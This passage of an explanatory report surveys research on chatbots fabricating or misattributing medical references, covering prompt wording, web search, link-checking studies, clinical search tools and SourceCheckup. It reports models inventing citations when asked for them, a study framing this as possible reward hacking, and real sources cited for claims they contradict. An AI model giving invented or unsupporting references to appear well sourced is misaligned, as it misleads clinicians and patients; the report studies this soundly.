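| Bed nets for malaria | 1,331 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Imaginary rare disease | 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

According to the formula, a model with ten times as many parameters can make up for a literature about 1,600 times smaller. But larger models still do worse on rare topics than on common ones. The largest model in the table does about as well on bed nets as the middle one does on infectious disease.

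These are rough estimates, since the formula explains only about 60% of the variation in the scores. A low score doesn't always mean that the model invented references, because real papers with wrong details or little relevance also score badly. Broad topics are also easier regardless of the model's training, because almost any famous medical paper is relevant to "health".

Smith co-founded the company whose program checked the references, which is a conflict of interest. The other researchers compared the program with 301 human judgements and found that it never accepted an invented reference but rejected some real ones.

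In the same study, the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The larger model could evidently recall less-cited papers, which may help explain why larger models invented fewer references in the test by Topaz and colleagues. A model's average fabrication rate can therefore improve while its performance on rare topics remains poor.

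### Differences between academic fields

Naser's audit gives a separate rate for each of its four fields. These rates use the strict matching threshold, which also rejects many real papers.

| Field | Below the strict threshold |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 26.6% |
| Biomedicine | 39.4% |
| Climate and environment | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

The number of papers in a field can't explain this order, because biomedicine has a far larger literature than artificial intelligence. Naser suggests that access matters more. Researchers in artificial intelligence post most of their work as free preprints and discuss it on blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. Naser's biomedical topics were popular ones, such as gene editing, mRNA vaccines and cancer immunotherapy, so the rate may be higher than 39.4% for more obscure subjects.

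Differences between fields persist in a much newer model. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. When the model did little reasoning, a program could verify 53.3% of the references in the worst field and 85.6% in the best. More reasoning raised the share in every field, by 1.8 to 12 percentage points. Some of the gap between fields may not reflect invention, because the program may have missed real works in fields that rely on books, and some fields had very few papers.

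One comparison found little difference between fields. Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, found that GPT-3.5 invented 15 of 55 references on biomedical topics (27%) and 11 of 47 on philosophy and psychology (23%). They deliberately left out highly specialised topics. If rarity matters more than field, this exclusion would make the fields look more alike.

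### Models prefer famous papers

When models cite real papers, they tend to cite well-known ones. In Naser's audit, the median citation count of the references that passed the strict threshold ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to more than 1,100 for GPT-5-nano, while a typical paper in the four fields had between 50 and 100. Between 77% and 92% of these references were free to read, compared with a little over half of the literature as a whole.

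Sociologists of science call this kind of advantage the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have plenty. *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023) reported it in environmental science and attributed it to Google Scholar's citation counts. But a model can favour famous papers without looking up citation counts if those papers appeared more often in its training data.

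Part of the apparent bias towards famous papers comes from how researchers measure it. Suppose a model tries to cite 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and gets 45 of the famous ones and 10 of the obscure ones right. Famous papers will make up 45 of its 55 real references, even though it tried to cite both kinds equally. But models also favour some papers over others when they don't have to recall them. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* gave 11 models 30 real papers at a time, drawn at random from a set of 120. All 11 concentrated their citations on much the same few papers, while human experts given the same task showed no comparable effect.

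Citing mostly famous papers can also make a model look more reliable. The two GPT-5 models in Naser's audit had the lowest rates of failed references and cited the most famous papers. Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and it and Kimi K2.5 cited the least famous papers. A model that rarely cites obscure papers has few chances to get those references wrong, but its lists will be of little use to someone who needs such papers.

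### What this means for rare diseases

None of these studies tested rare diseases as a group, so the following is an inference from the evidence on rare topics. Much of what doctors know about a rare disease comes from case reports and small series of patients, which few other papers cite. Even the best-known paper on such a disease may have far fewer than 1,000 citations. Most of these papers probably appear only a few times in the training data of a model that answers from memory.

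That could lead to three kinds of bad answer. The model may invent a plausible case series, naming a real specialist and a suitable journal. It may give the title of a real paper with the wrong co-authors and numbers, as GPT-4o often did for body dysmorphic disorder. Or it may cite a famous trial in a more common disease, so that every reference exists when checked but the list leaves out the evidence the doctor needed. Asking for recent papers is likely to make the problem worse, since recent papers also tend to have few citations.

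A chatbot with a low average fabrication rate may therefore still invent many references about a rare disease, since the average comes mostly from questions about common ones. Readers are also less likely to notice these inventions. A cardiologist may realise that a famous-sounding trial of a common blood pressure drug doesn't exist, but a doctor seeing their first case of a rare disease usually won't know which papers to expect.

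## Does the way of asking change the rate?

In controlled tests, asking chatbots for recent papers made the references they gave from memory much less reliable, and asking for PMIDs alone made them nearly useless. There is much less evidence on whether telling a chatbot not to make anything up helps.

### Asking for references at all

Naser had ten models explain 101 topics without listing papers. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, so none contained an invented one. Naser concludes that models invent references because people ask for them.

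However, both the general instructions and the question itself told the models not to cite papers. The result shows that models can follow such an instruction, but not what they do when a user asks a medical question without mentioning references. The models also had no web search, whereas many consumer chatbots search and list their sources unprompted.

Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, made a fairer comparison. In August 2025 they asked nine chatbots or chatbot modes six patient questions about surgery, such as the risks of gallbladder removal. They asked each question once on its own and once with "Please provide references" added. They counted a reference as hallucinated if it was fabricated, nonexistent or irrelevant.

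| Chatbot | References per answer, not requested | References per answer, requested | Hallucinated when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4.2 | 10% |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | 0 | 4.7 | 25% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 33.6% |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 10.7 | 14.3 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3 | 11.0 | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 0% |
| Perplexity Search | 9.3 | 17.7 | 0% |
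| Perplexity Research | 31.0 | 46.0 | 0% |

Five of the nine gave references without being asked, and none of those five hallucinated any in either condition. The other four gave references only when asked, and all four hallucinated some. Web search probably explains the difference, since a chatbot that has just searched has real pages to list, but Sidhu and colleagues do not say which answers used it. The rates for Grok 3 and the two DeepSeek modes are each based on fewer than 30 references, too few to rank them reliably.

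Chatbots' references can also be unreliable when users don't ask for them. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, librarians could not verify most of the unrequested references that GPT-4 gave.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the same open models answered 900 questions, a third of them medical, under four wordings. Among models trained to follow instructions, 34.2% of answers contained at least one invented citation when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also asked for at least two academic citations, the share rose to 73.7% (57.2% under the study's original checking procedure, which was later corrected). Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources gave about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. The effect was about as large for medical questions as for the others.

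These figures are shares of answers with at least one invented reference, so they rise partly because answers contain more references. Across all the models, the request raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. If each reference has a 40% chance of being invented, the chance that an answer contains an invented reference is 40% with one reference and 1 − 0.6² = 64% with two.

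The study also tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Three of them invented fewer citations when the prompt asked for citations, mainly because they stopped citing. One explanation is that models trained to follow instructions produce sources on request even when they can't recall any. Training that rewards answers for looking well sourced could produce the same behaviour, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

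### Asking for recent papers

Every model in Naser's audit did worse when asked for recent papers. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and the other asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. With the first prompt, 55.0% of references failed the strict matching threshold, compared with 74.1% with the second. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

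The direction of this result is more reliable than the percentages. The rates for recent and influential papers are both higher than the audit's overall rate of 41.7%, which would be impossible if together they covered all its references. The discrepancy is probably due to another task in the audit, in which models picked five papers from a list they were given. The comparison leaves that task out, but the overall rate and the averages for each model seem to include it.

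The audit's totals imply 606 such answers per model, or about 3,030 references that each model only had to copy. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references in all, so perhaps only about 525 came from memory. Its average of 11.4%, the lowest in the audit, may therefore be a poor measure of how well it recalls papers.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* isolates the effect of dates better because it used the same 144 questions, 24 of them about medicine and health, with and without a date limit. The limit was a range of publication years ending in 2025, typically about five years long. Four models without search wrote a paragraph with references for each question. The table gives the share of references that a program could match to a real publication.

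| Request | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Five, within a range of recent years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Eight, in a survey of several approaches | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Five, without claiming access to memorised documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Eight, with all three conditions | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

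Limiting references to a date range cut the share that the program could match to real papers by more than two thirds for every model. The program could not match most of the references given under this limit, though at most 2.6% had a date outside the range, an error that a reader can see at a glance.

Some of the unmatched references were real. The program left about half of all references undecided, and in a manual check of 35 of these, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. The share of references matched is therefore better for comparing requests than for estimating how many references each model invented.

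In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and looked at the publication years in the 331,809 references they received. Their program searched for each title in a computer science index, Google Scholar and the wider web, and rejected 50.3% of the references because it found no close match. The rejection rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 21.8% and GPT-5 at 50.9%. The team checked 400 rejected references by hand and found that the program was right about 392.

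Among references dated 2000, 27.61% were invalid. The share rose steadily with the year, reaching 98.75% for references dated 2025.

Training cutoffs explain much of this increase. Without search, a model has no information about papers published after its training text ends. Xu and colleagues tested models released between December 2024 and September 2025, so most papers from 2025 were probably missing from the models' training text. Papers published just before a cutoff had little time to gather citations, which would make the rate climb gradually instead of jumping at the cutoff.

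However, the curve does not directly measure the effect of asking for recent work. Xu and colleagues sorted references by the year each model had written, and the year in an invented reference is also invented. If models tend to put recent dates on invented references, the fabrication rate will be higher for recent years even if the models recall recent papers fairly well. The experiment with a date limit avoids this problem, and it also found a large effect.

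Newer models have later training cutoffs, so they should be able to recall papers from 2025 that these models could not. But the newest papers, which are the ones clinicians want when they ask for the latest evidence, will always be the hardest to recall.

### Asking for a citation style or an identifier

Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, tested whether the citation format requested affects the accuracy of the references. The team, led from the US National Library of Medicine, put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked for citations in seven formats. Three were styles common in medicine (Vancouver, AMA and the library's own NLM style), two were styles more common in other fields (APA and MLA), and two were identifiers alone (a PMID or a DOI).

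GPT-5 split each answer into claims with their citations, and a PubMed tool tried to match each citation to a paper. Med-V1, a small language model the team had trained for this task, then checked whether the paper's title and abstract supported the claim. The ranges for unsupported claims in the first two rows of the table cover all five written styles.

| Format | Citations matched to a PubMed paper | Unsupported claims, GPT-4o | Unsupported claims, GPT-5 |
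|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, AMA or NLM | 61.4–83.3% | 42.8–55.8% | 44.9–53.0% |
| APA or MLA | 44.6–50.4% | 42.8–55.8% | 44.9–53.0% |
| DOI alone | A minority | Over 80% | 47.5% |
| PMID alone | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |

The shares of unsupported claims cover only citations the tool could match. Med-V1 makes mistakes, and an abstract may omit a finding in the full paper. But these problems affect every format, so they can't easily explain why PMIDs did so much worse than the written styles.

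The PMID result shows how a fabrication rate can mislead. Every PMID belonged to a real paper, so by the usual definition the models fabricated nothing, but most of the papers were about something else. For one claim about emollients (skin moisturisers), GPT-5 gave the PMID of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

This happens because PubMed issues PMIDs in sequence. The average PMID in the human experts' answers was 27,696,376, which belongs to an article from 2016. Most numbers near it belong to other papers that PubMed indexed around the same time. A model that has learned only the approximate size of a PMID will therefore usually produce one that exists. A random paper has almost no chance of supporting a particular medical claim, so the few supported claims suggest that the models had memorized some PMIDs.

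DOIs, by contrast, don't form a single numbered series, so a made-up DOI is more likely to lead nowhere, which at least alerts the reader. But some lead to unrelated papers, as many of GPT-4o's did in the mental health reviews. When one of GPT-5's DOIs matched a paper, that paper supported the claim about as often as with the written styles, so GPT-5 had probably learned some DOIs correctly.

Even in a full reference, the PMID is often the least accurate part, as it was in the orthopaedic test by Bernstein and colleagues. Jin and colleagues tested PMIDs only on their own, so their result is not a reason to leave PMIDs out of full references. With a full reference, the reader can tell that something is wrong if the PMID leads to a paper with a different title, a check that isn't possible when the answer contains only the number.

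The gap between the medical styles and APA or MLA is harder to interpret. Models may recall medical papers better in the styles that medical journals use. The PubMed tool may also recognise those styles more easily, and Jin and colleagues count every failed match as a fabrication. Running real references through the tool in all five styles would show how much of the gap comes from the tool. Until someone does this, the result is a weak reason to prefer Vancouver style.

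### Asking for more references or more reasoning

Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found that the number had no consistent effect on the fabrication rate. In the cardiology study, however, ChatGPT-5 invented references only in the longer lists, possibly because it first listed the papers it could cite most reliably and then started inventing.

Their prompt may have hidden an effect. The models were told to return exactly the number of references requested and not to return an empty list. Even the shortest list had ten references, and a model may already have run out of papers it can recall by that point.

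The survey request in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* asked for eight citations instead of five. The share of citations matched to real papers rose by 9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and fell by 7 for Qwen. But the request also asked the models to describe several approaches to the subject, so the number of citations alone may not explain these changes. Narrowing the subject also had mixed effects. GPT-4o's specialised mental health reviews did not always have a higher fabrication rate than its general ones.

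Xu and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning, but switched it on together with web search. The average invalid rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. GPT-5's rate rose by 16 points and that of Baidu's ERNIE fell by 8, while nine of the 13 models changed by less than one point. The team reached the models through a third-party service, so the settings may not have switched on each company's own search and reasoning tools, which makes the result weak evidence about either technique.

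The evidence on how much a model reasons is better than the evidence on asking it to reason. Mobini and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 gave more verifiable references in every field tested when it reasoned more.

Giving a model an example paper can make its references worse. Xu and colleagues used a prompt that named a representative paper in each field. For artificial intelligence, Grok 4 Fast produced no valid references, and most of its titles combined parts of the examples.

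Asking again doesn't seem to help either. When Ettien and colleagues repeated their requests within a conversation, each tool's rate stayed roughly the same.

### Telling the chatbot not to invent

Researchers have often told models not to fabricate references, but have rarely tested whether this helps. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* included the instruction in its prompt, and all three models still invented references. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. Both studies show that a warning doesn't prevent fabrication, but neither tested a prompt without the warning, so they don't show whether it reduces the rate.

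The closest controlled test is in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*. One of its prompts included a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. With that prompt, 31.9% of answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7% when models received only the question. The total number of citations fell from 9,414 to 4,950.

Fewer citations mean fewer chances to invent one, but these counts don't show whether the remaining citations were more reliable. A useful test of such an instruction would count real references as well as invented ones. Suppose a chatbot normally gives ten references, five of them invented, and with a warning gives four, one of them invented. The fabrication rate falls from 50% to 25%, but the user also loses two of the five real papers. A clinician who checks every reference may accept that loss, but someone compiling a systematic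 review may not.

The effect probably also depends on the model. The models in that test had 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. Most models Topaz and colleagues tested rarely or never declined, so permission to decline might affect them more.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* tested an instruction not to claim access to memorised documents and found only small effects. GPT-4o's matched share fell by 6 points, and Claude Sonnet's did not clearly change. The models also left out more DOIs, which made their references harder to check.

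The common advice to assign the model a role has even less support. Naser told every model it was a research assistant, and Xu and colleagues told every model it was a senior academic research assistant. Neither study tried the same request without the role, so their results can't show whether assigning one helps. The experiments on dates and instructions used only one wording for each condition, so a small change of phrasing might give a different result.

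## Does web search stop chatbots inventing references?

Web search removes most invented references, and how many remain depends on the system and the request. Elicit and Consensus, which search indexes of papers, invented none in a test of more than 100 references each. But Bernstein and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5, with search available, invented about 7% of its references on orthopaedic guidelines.

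### How a search-enabled answer is made

When a chatbot uses search, a program finds documents that seem relevant and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), a neurology study, explains that the documents can come from a database or a web search.

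The reader then sees links beside the text. In some systems a program attaches the addresses that the search returned, while in others the model writes each address itself. Invented references can still appear in the answer in several ways.

A chatbot with web search switched on sometimes doesn't search. Kutluay and Kondil had web search on when they tested ChatGPT-5.3 on open fractures, but the output didn't show whether it had searched. They also asked for a treatment plan first and references afterwards, so the chatbot had to find support for text it had already written.

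The model may also search, find too few papers and complete the list from memory. That probably happened in the cardiology study *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, where ChatGPT-5 could search the web but invented references in its longer lists. For each of these lists, the researchers asked for as many clinical studies as a published systematic review of the topic had included, between 11 and 22. ChatGPT invented 10 of the 59 references, all of them after the eleventh in a list. Nine of the ten were among the last eleven references in the list of 22. The systematic review had found 22 real studies on that topic, so the researchers seem to have asked for more than ChatGPT had found. Their own explanation, that they had asked for more than the evidence could supply, seems less likely.

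Chatbots also make mistakes when copying real references. Pastucha and colleagues noticed that when a chatbot added wrong authors to a real paper, the names often seemed to come from other works listed on the same page. Wrong DOIs sometimes differed from the right ones only in the last digit. These mistakes make a reference inaccurate rather than invented, but a miscopied web address may lead nowhere, and a reader can't easily tell such a reference from an invented one.

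A system can't invent a link if it can cite only documents in a fixed collection or pages it has opened. Commercial chatbots may also write web addresses from memory, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026).

### Nine chatbots on common operations

The surgical study by Sidhu and colleagues does not report the search settings, so its evidence is only indirect. The five chatbots that cited sources without being asked were also the only ones with no hallucinated references. The study's averages per answer imply that these five gave 110 to 462 references each (183 for Grok 4), while ChatGPT-5 gave 74 and the other three gave 25 to 29 each. Grok 3 had the highest hallucination rate, 34%, which is about ten references.

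ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-5 Think use the same underlying model. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the Think version's better references to its reasoning and retrieval, but they did not test each separately.

Some of the hallucinated references in the study looked like good sources, with plausible article titles or made-up addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic.

A chatbot that searches may also cite different kinds of sources. Only about half of the references from Perplexity Research and ChatGPT-5 Think were journal articles, and many of the others were web pages from hospitals, charities and health sites. A web page is easier to cite correctly than a paper because the citation needs only a working address, so a fabrication rate of zero in this study is less impressive than one in a test where chatbots must give ten journal articles with authors, volumes and pages.

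A real reference can still be a poor source. More than half of ChatGPT-5's references were to health portals, news sites and blogs, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers.

### Links that probably never existed

Rao and colleagues had too many links to check by hand, so they used a program that tried to open each one and counted it as dead if the site returned an error or did not respond. The program then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and the team classed dead links without one as hallucinated, meaning that they had probably never existed.

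Their first set of links came from answers that other researchers had already collected. The questions were 100 research tasks in Chinese and English on subjects such as finance, science and technology. Eight of the ten systems used ordinary search. The other two were research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report from what they find.

| System | Links | Dead | Probably never existed |
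|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

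The paper reports 53,090 links in this set, but the ten systems' links total only 23,269. The larger figure probably includes links from some of the 13 systems that the team left out. Three of those produced only links that looked hallucinated, and the team excluded them because they did not seem to have searched the web. The 3% to 13% range therefore applies to systems that appeared to be searching.

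The two research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects its rate, which was almost three times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the combined 7.7% for OpenAI's four ordinary search systems. These results are therefore a reason to distrust Gemini's agent, but not research agents in general.

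The difference matters more because agents cite so many pages. Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per report, of which about 15 probably never existed, compared with one or two of the roughly 41 from OpenAI's. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes combine the addresses of several retrieved pages into a new one, and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They could not check either idea without access to the companies' systems.

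About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, so the agent had probably found real pages through an out-of-date index. None of the dead links from the four ordinary OpenAI systems had an archived copy, which suggests the models wrote those addresses without retrieving them. However, each of these systems had only about 18 to 35 dead links.

### Why a dead link may not be an invented one

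A page can move or disappear after a search engine has indexed it. A program may also fail to open a page that a person can read, because many academic publishers block automated visits. Rao and colleagues counted links with failed connections as dead, but not links that were explicitly blocked. When they used a real browser to retry 65 links with failed connections, about half led to a working site.

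The archive is also incomplete. If it never saved a page that later disappeared, the link to that page will look invented. These gaps push the rates up, so the true rates could be lower than 3% to 13%. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count blocked links as dead. But nearly all the blocked links they retested led to working sites, so leaving them out can't have hidden many invented ones.

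A link test can also miss invented references. It doesn't count references printed without a link, and it passes an invented paper if the link opens an unrelated page.

These problems matter most for the medical results, which come from a second set of 168,021 links. Three systems with web search gave these links in their answers to expert-written questions in 32 fields.

| System | Links | Dead, all fields | Dead, healthcare |
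|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61,407 | 9.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83,736 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22,878 | 4.2% | 5.3% |

Only Claude did much worse in healthcare than overall. GPT-5.1 had a lower rate there, although Rao and colleagues describe healthcare as a problem for all three systems.

The healthcare figures don't measure how often the models invented addresses, because the team took the addresses from the source lists that the companies' search tools returned, not from the text the models wrote. The models therefore had little chance to make any up, and most of the dead addresses were probably pages that had moved, disappeared or failed to load for the program.

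The ranking of the three systems is also unstable. Before giving the models a link-checking tool, the team remeasured the share of dead links on a fifth of the questions, using slightly different rules. This time GPT-5.1 had the highest share, at 16.0%, followed by Gemini at 6.1% and Claude at 4.9%.

### Tools built for clinicians and researchers

OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for health professionals, has invented no references in the independent tests that counted them. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026) describes how the tool answers a question with a summary and a list of linked references. Verified health professionals and students in the United States and Canada can use it free because advertising pays for it.

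Much of what the review says about OpenEvidence's sources comes from the company. OpenEvidence says its model specialises in peer-reviewed medical research, and it has announced licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Cochrane and others. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, calls it a search engine and says every answer comes with sources. These claims suggest why it might invent few references, but they are not test results, and Martyniuk and McNeil did not test for invented references either.

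The independent evidence comes from small studies. Ettien and colleagues found no invented references from OpenEvidence in 2024, but all five other chatbots they tested invented some. The hypospadias study also found none from OpenEvidence. In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* (2026), on eye disease, OpenEvidence scored highest for citations, ahead of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot and Grok.

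The librarians' test covered fewer papers than it seems to. OpenEvidence gave them 94 references on teach-back, but many were repeats. We can calculate from the study's measure of overlap between the librarians' results that at most about 21 were different papers. On neutropenic diets, all five librarians received the same six articles. None of these 27 papers was invented, but even if we treat them as independent, that result is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 13%.

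Ettien and colleagues suggest that OpenEvidence may find references through the existing search functions of medical collections instead of having its model generate them. If so, that design is the main reason for its low fabrication rate, and other tools built the same way should have low rates too.

The cardiology study supports this idea. It tested ChatGPT-5 and the free versions of three research tools between August 2025 and January 2026. Elicit and Consensus search scholarly indexes, and Scite combines its own citation database with the open web. None of the three invented a reference. This agrees with an earlier test by Aljamaan and colleagues, in which Elicit and SciSpace got every title right.

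### What fewer inventions can cost

A tool that returns only real papers can still return irrelevant ones. In the cardiology study, three heart specialists rated the papers without knowing which tool had found them. They typically judged 90% of ChatGPT-5's papers relevant to the question but only 20% of Scite's, although all of Scite's were real.

In the librarians' test, OpenEvidence's references were all relevant, but its two lists contained at most about 27 papers. Two simple PubMed searches found 41 relevant papers, along with 93 irrelevant ones. A clinician who needs a few good papers quickly may therefore prefer OpenEvidence, but someone compiling a systematic review can't rely on it.

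OpenEvidence's reference lists can also change from month to month. Martyniuk and McNeil asked its in-depth mode about cervical screening on 15 April 2026 and got 13 references. On 13 May the same question produced 23. UpToDate, a medical reference work, listed 74 on the same subject. Of OpenEvidence's first 13 references, 12 were from American sources, which is a problem for a doctor who follows another country's guidelines.

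Refusals are harder to assess. OpenEvidence rejected a request for a poem about medicine as outside its scope, which is no loss to a clinician. Refusing to answer a medical question because it found no suitable paper would be a loss, so a fabrication rate needs to be reported with the share of medical questions the tool answered.

### How many invented references does search remove?

The cleanest comparison is to ask the same model the same questions with search off and on. Pastucha and colleagues did this with ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as part of a test of six configurations on ear, nose and throat guidelines. The two configurations with search gave more accurate references than the four without it, but even the better one, ChatGPT-4.1, got only 51% of its references right. The study shows that search reduces errors, but not how many invented references search prevents, because it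 reports wholly false references only as a range for each brand.

Pastucha and colleagues also say that search weakened the link between a paper's citation count and the accuracy of references, which would help with rare topics. But the link was statistically significant only for the oldest version of ChatGPT they tested, so the newer models may have weakened it without search.

The next table compares different tests of the same models. For the first three models, the rates without search come from the biomedical passages of Topaz and colleagues, and the rates with search come from Rao and colleagues. For the last two, the rates without search come from the neurocritical care study, and the rates with search come from Sidhu and colleagues and from Kutluay and Kondil.

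| Model | Invented without search | Invented with search on or probably on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% of references | 4.6% of links |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% of references | 4.8% of links |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.1% of references | 5.4% of links |
| Grok 4 | 50% of references | 0 of 183 references |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% of references | 33.3% of references |

For the first three models, the rate with search is about a seventh to a seventeenth of the rate without it. Search doesn't account for the whole difference, because linking to any suitable web page is easier than recalling one particular paper. Search also does better when links are compared with links, but the gap is smaller. Rao and colleagues cite a medical study by Wu and colleagues in which 30% to 60% of links from models without web access were invalid. With search, 5% to 19% of the links in the first set were dead.

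GPT-5.3 is the exception, but its two rates are not directly comparable, and it may not have searched at all. Perplexity's results also vary. It invented 3% of its references for the librarians and none for the surgeons, but De Caro and colleagues could not trace 8 of the 27 articles it gave them in March 2026.

Search therefore seems to remove all or nearly all invented references only in tools that take their references from an index of real papers, such as Elicit, Consensus and probably OpenEvidence, although the tests are small. In general chatbots, it removes most of them when the model actually searches and the list is short. Switching search on doesn't guarantee that the model will search or that the list will be short, so a reader should treat a reference without a link, or one near the end of a long list, as if the chatbot had written it from memory.

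## When the reference is real, does it support the statement?

Often it does not. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) estimate that the pages cited in Google's AI-written health answers supported only about 57% of the statements they were attached to. Human authors also cite real papers that don't support their statements, but less often. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) put the error rate in the medical literature at 16.9%.

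If a reader can't find a cited paper, that is a warning that it may be invented. When the paper is real, the title and authors are correct and the subject is usually right, so the reader has to read the relevant passage to discover that it says something else. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A list of links often settles only the first. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which counted nonexistent titles, describes real references attached to claims they do not make as more common and harder to detect.

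Checking only that references exist can therefore miss most of the bad ones. In the citation-format test by Jin and colleagues, multiplying the best matching rate for any written style by the best support rate for any written style still gives fewer than half of the citations as both traceable and supportive.

### SourceCheckup

The best-known test of support in medicine is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford University described in early 2024 and published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), the team's account of the first version, explains the method. A program wrote medical questions from three kinds of text: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Each chatbot answered the questions and cited sources. The program split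 every answer into statements and had GPT-4 judge whether the sources supported each one. The first version covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

Under a lenient rule, a statement passed if any source in the same answer supported it, even one cited for a different sentence. An answer counted as fully supported only if all its statements passed.

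To test GPT-4 as a judge, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements with their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This doesn't show that it judged better than a doctor, because a consensus removes some individual mistakes. Suppose three doctors each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and err independently. Any two of them will agree on 82% of cases, but a fourth doctor of the same skill will agree with their majority on about 88%. The result suggests that GPT-4 judged about as well as a doctor, which is good enough for counting how many statements their sources support.

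Of the five models, only GPT-4 with web search reliably gave working links. Even so, up to 30% of its statements had no support in any of its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Google's Gemini Pro did worst, with as few as 10% of its answers fully supported. The other four models often gave links that did not open, so their results combine invented references with real ones that don't support the statement. The figure for GPT-4 with search is therefore a better measure of how often real references fail to support a statement.

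The published version tested seven models. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. All these models are now old.

GPT-4 with search wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but the paper it cited had concluded the opposite. In another answer, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the chest in one direction. The source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and need less energy. Checking that this source existed and was about defibrillators would not have revealed the error.

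Chatbots' answers to patients' questions were the least likely to be fully supported. Even GPT-4 with search fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts. Those questions often have no settled answer and draw on several areas of medicine, so a single page is less likely to cover everything the chatbot says.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

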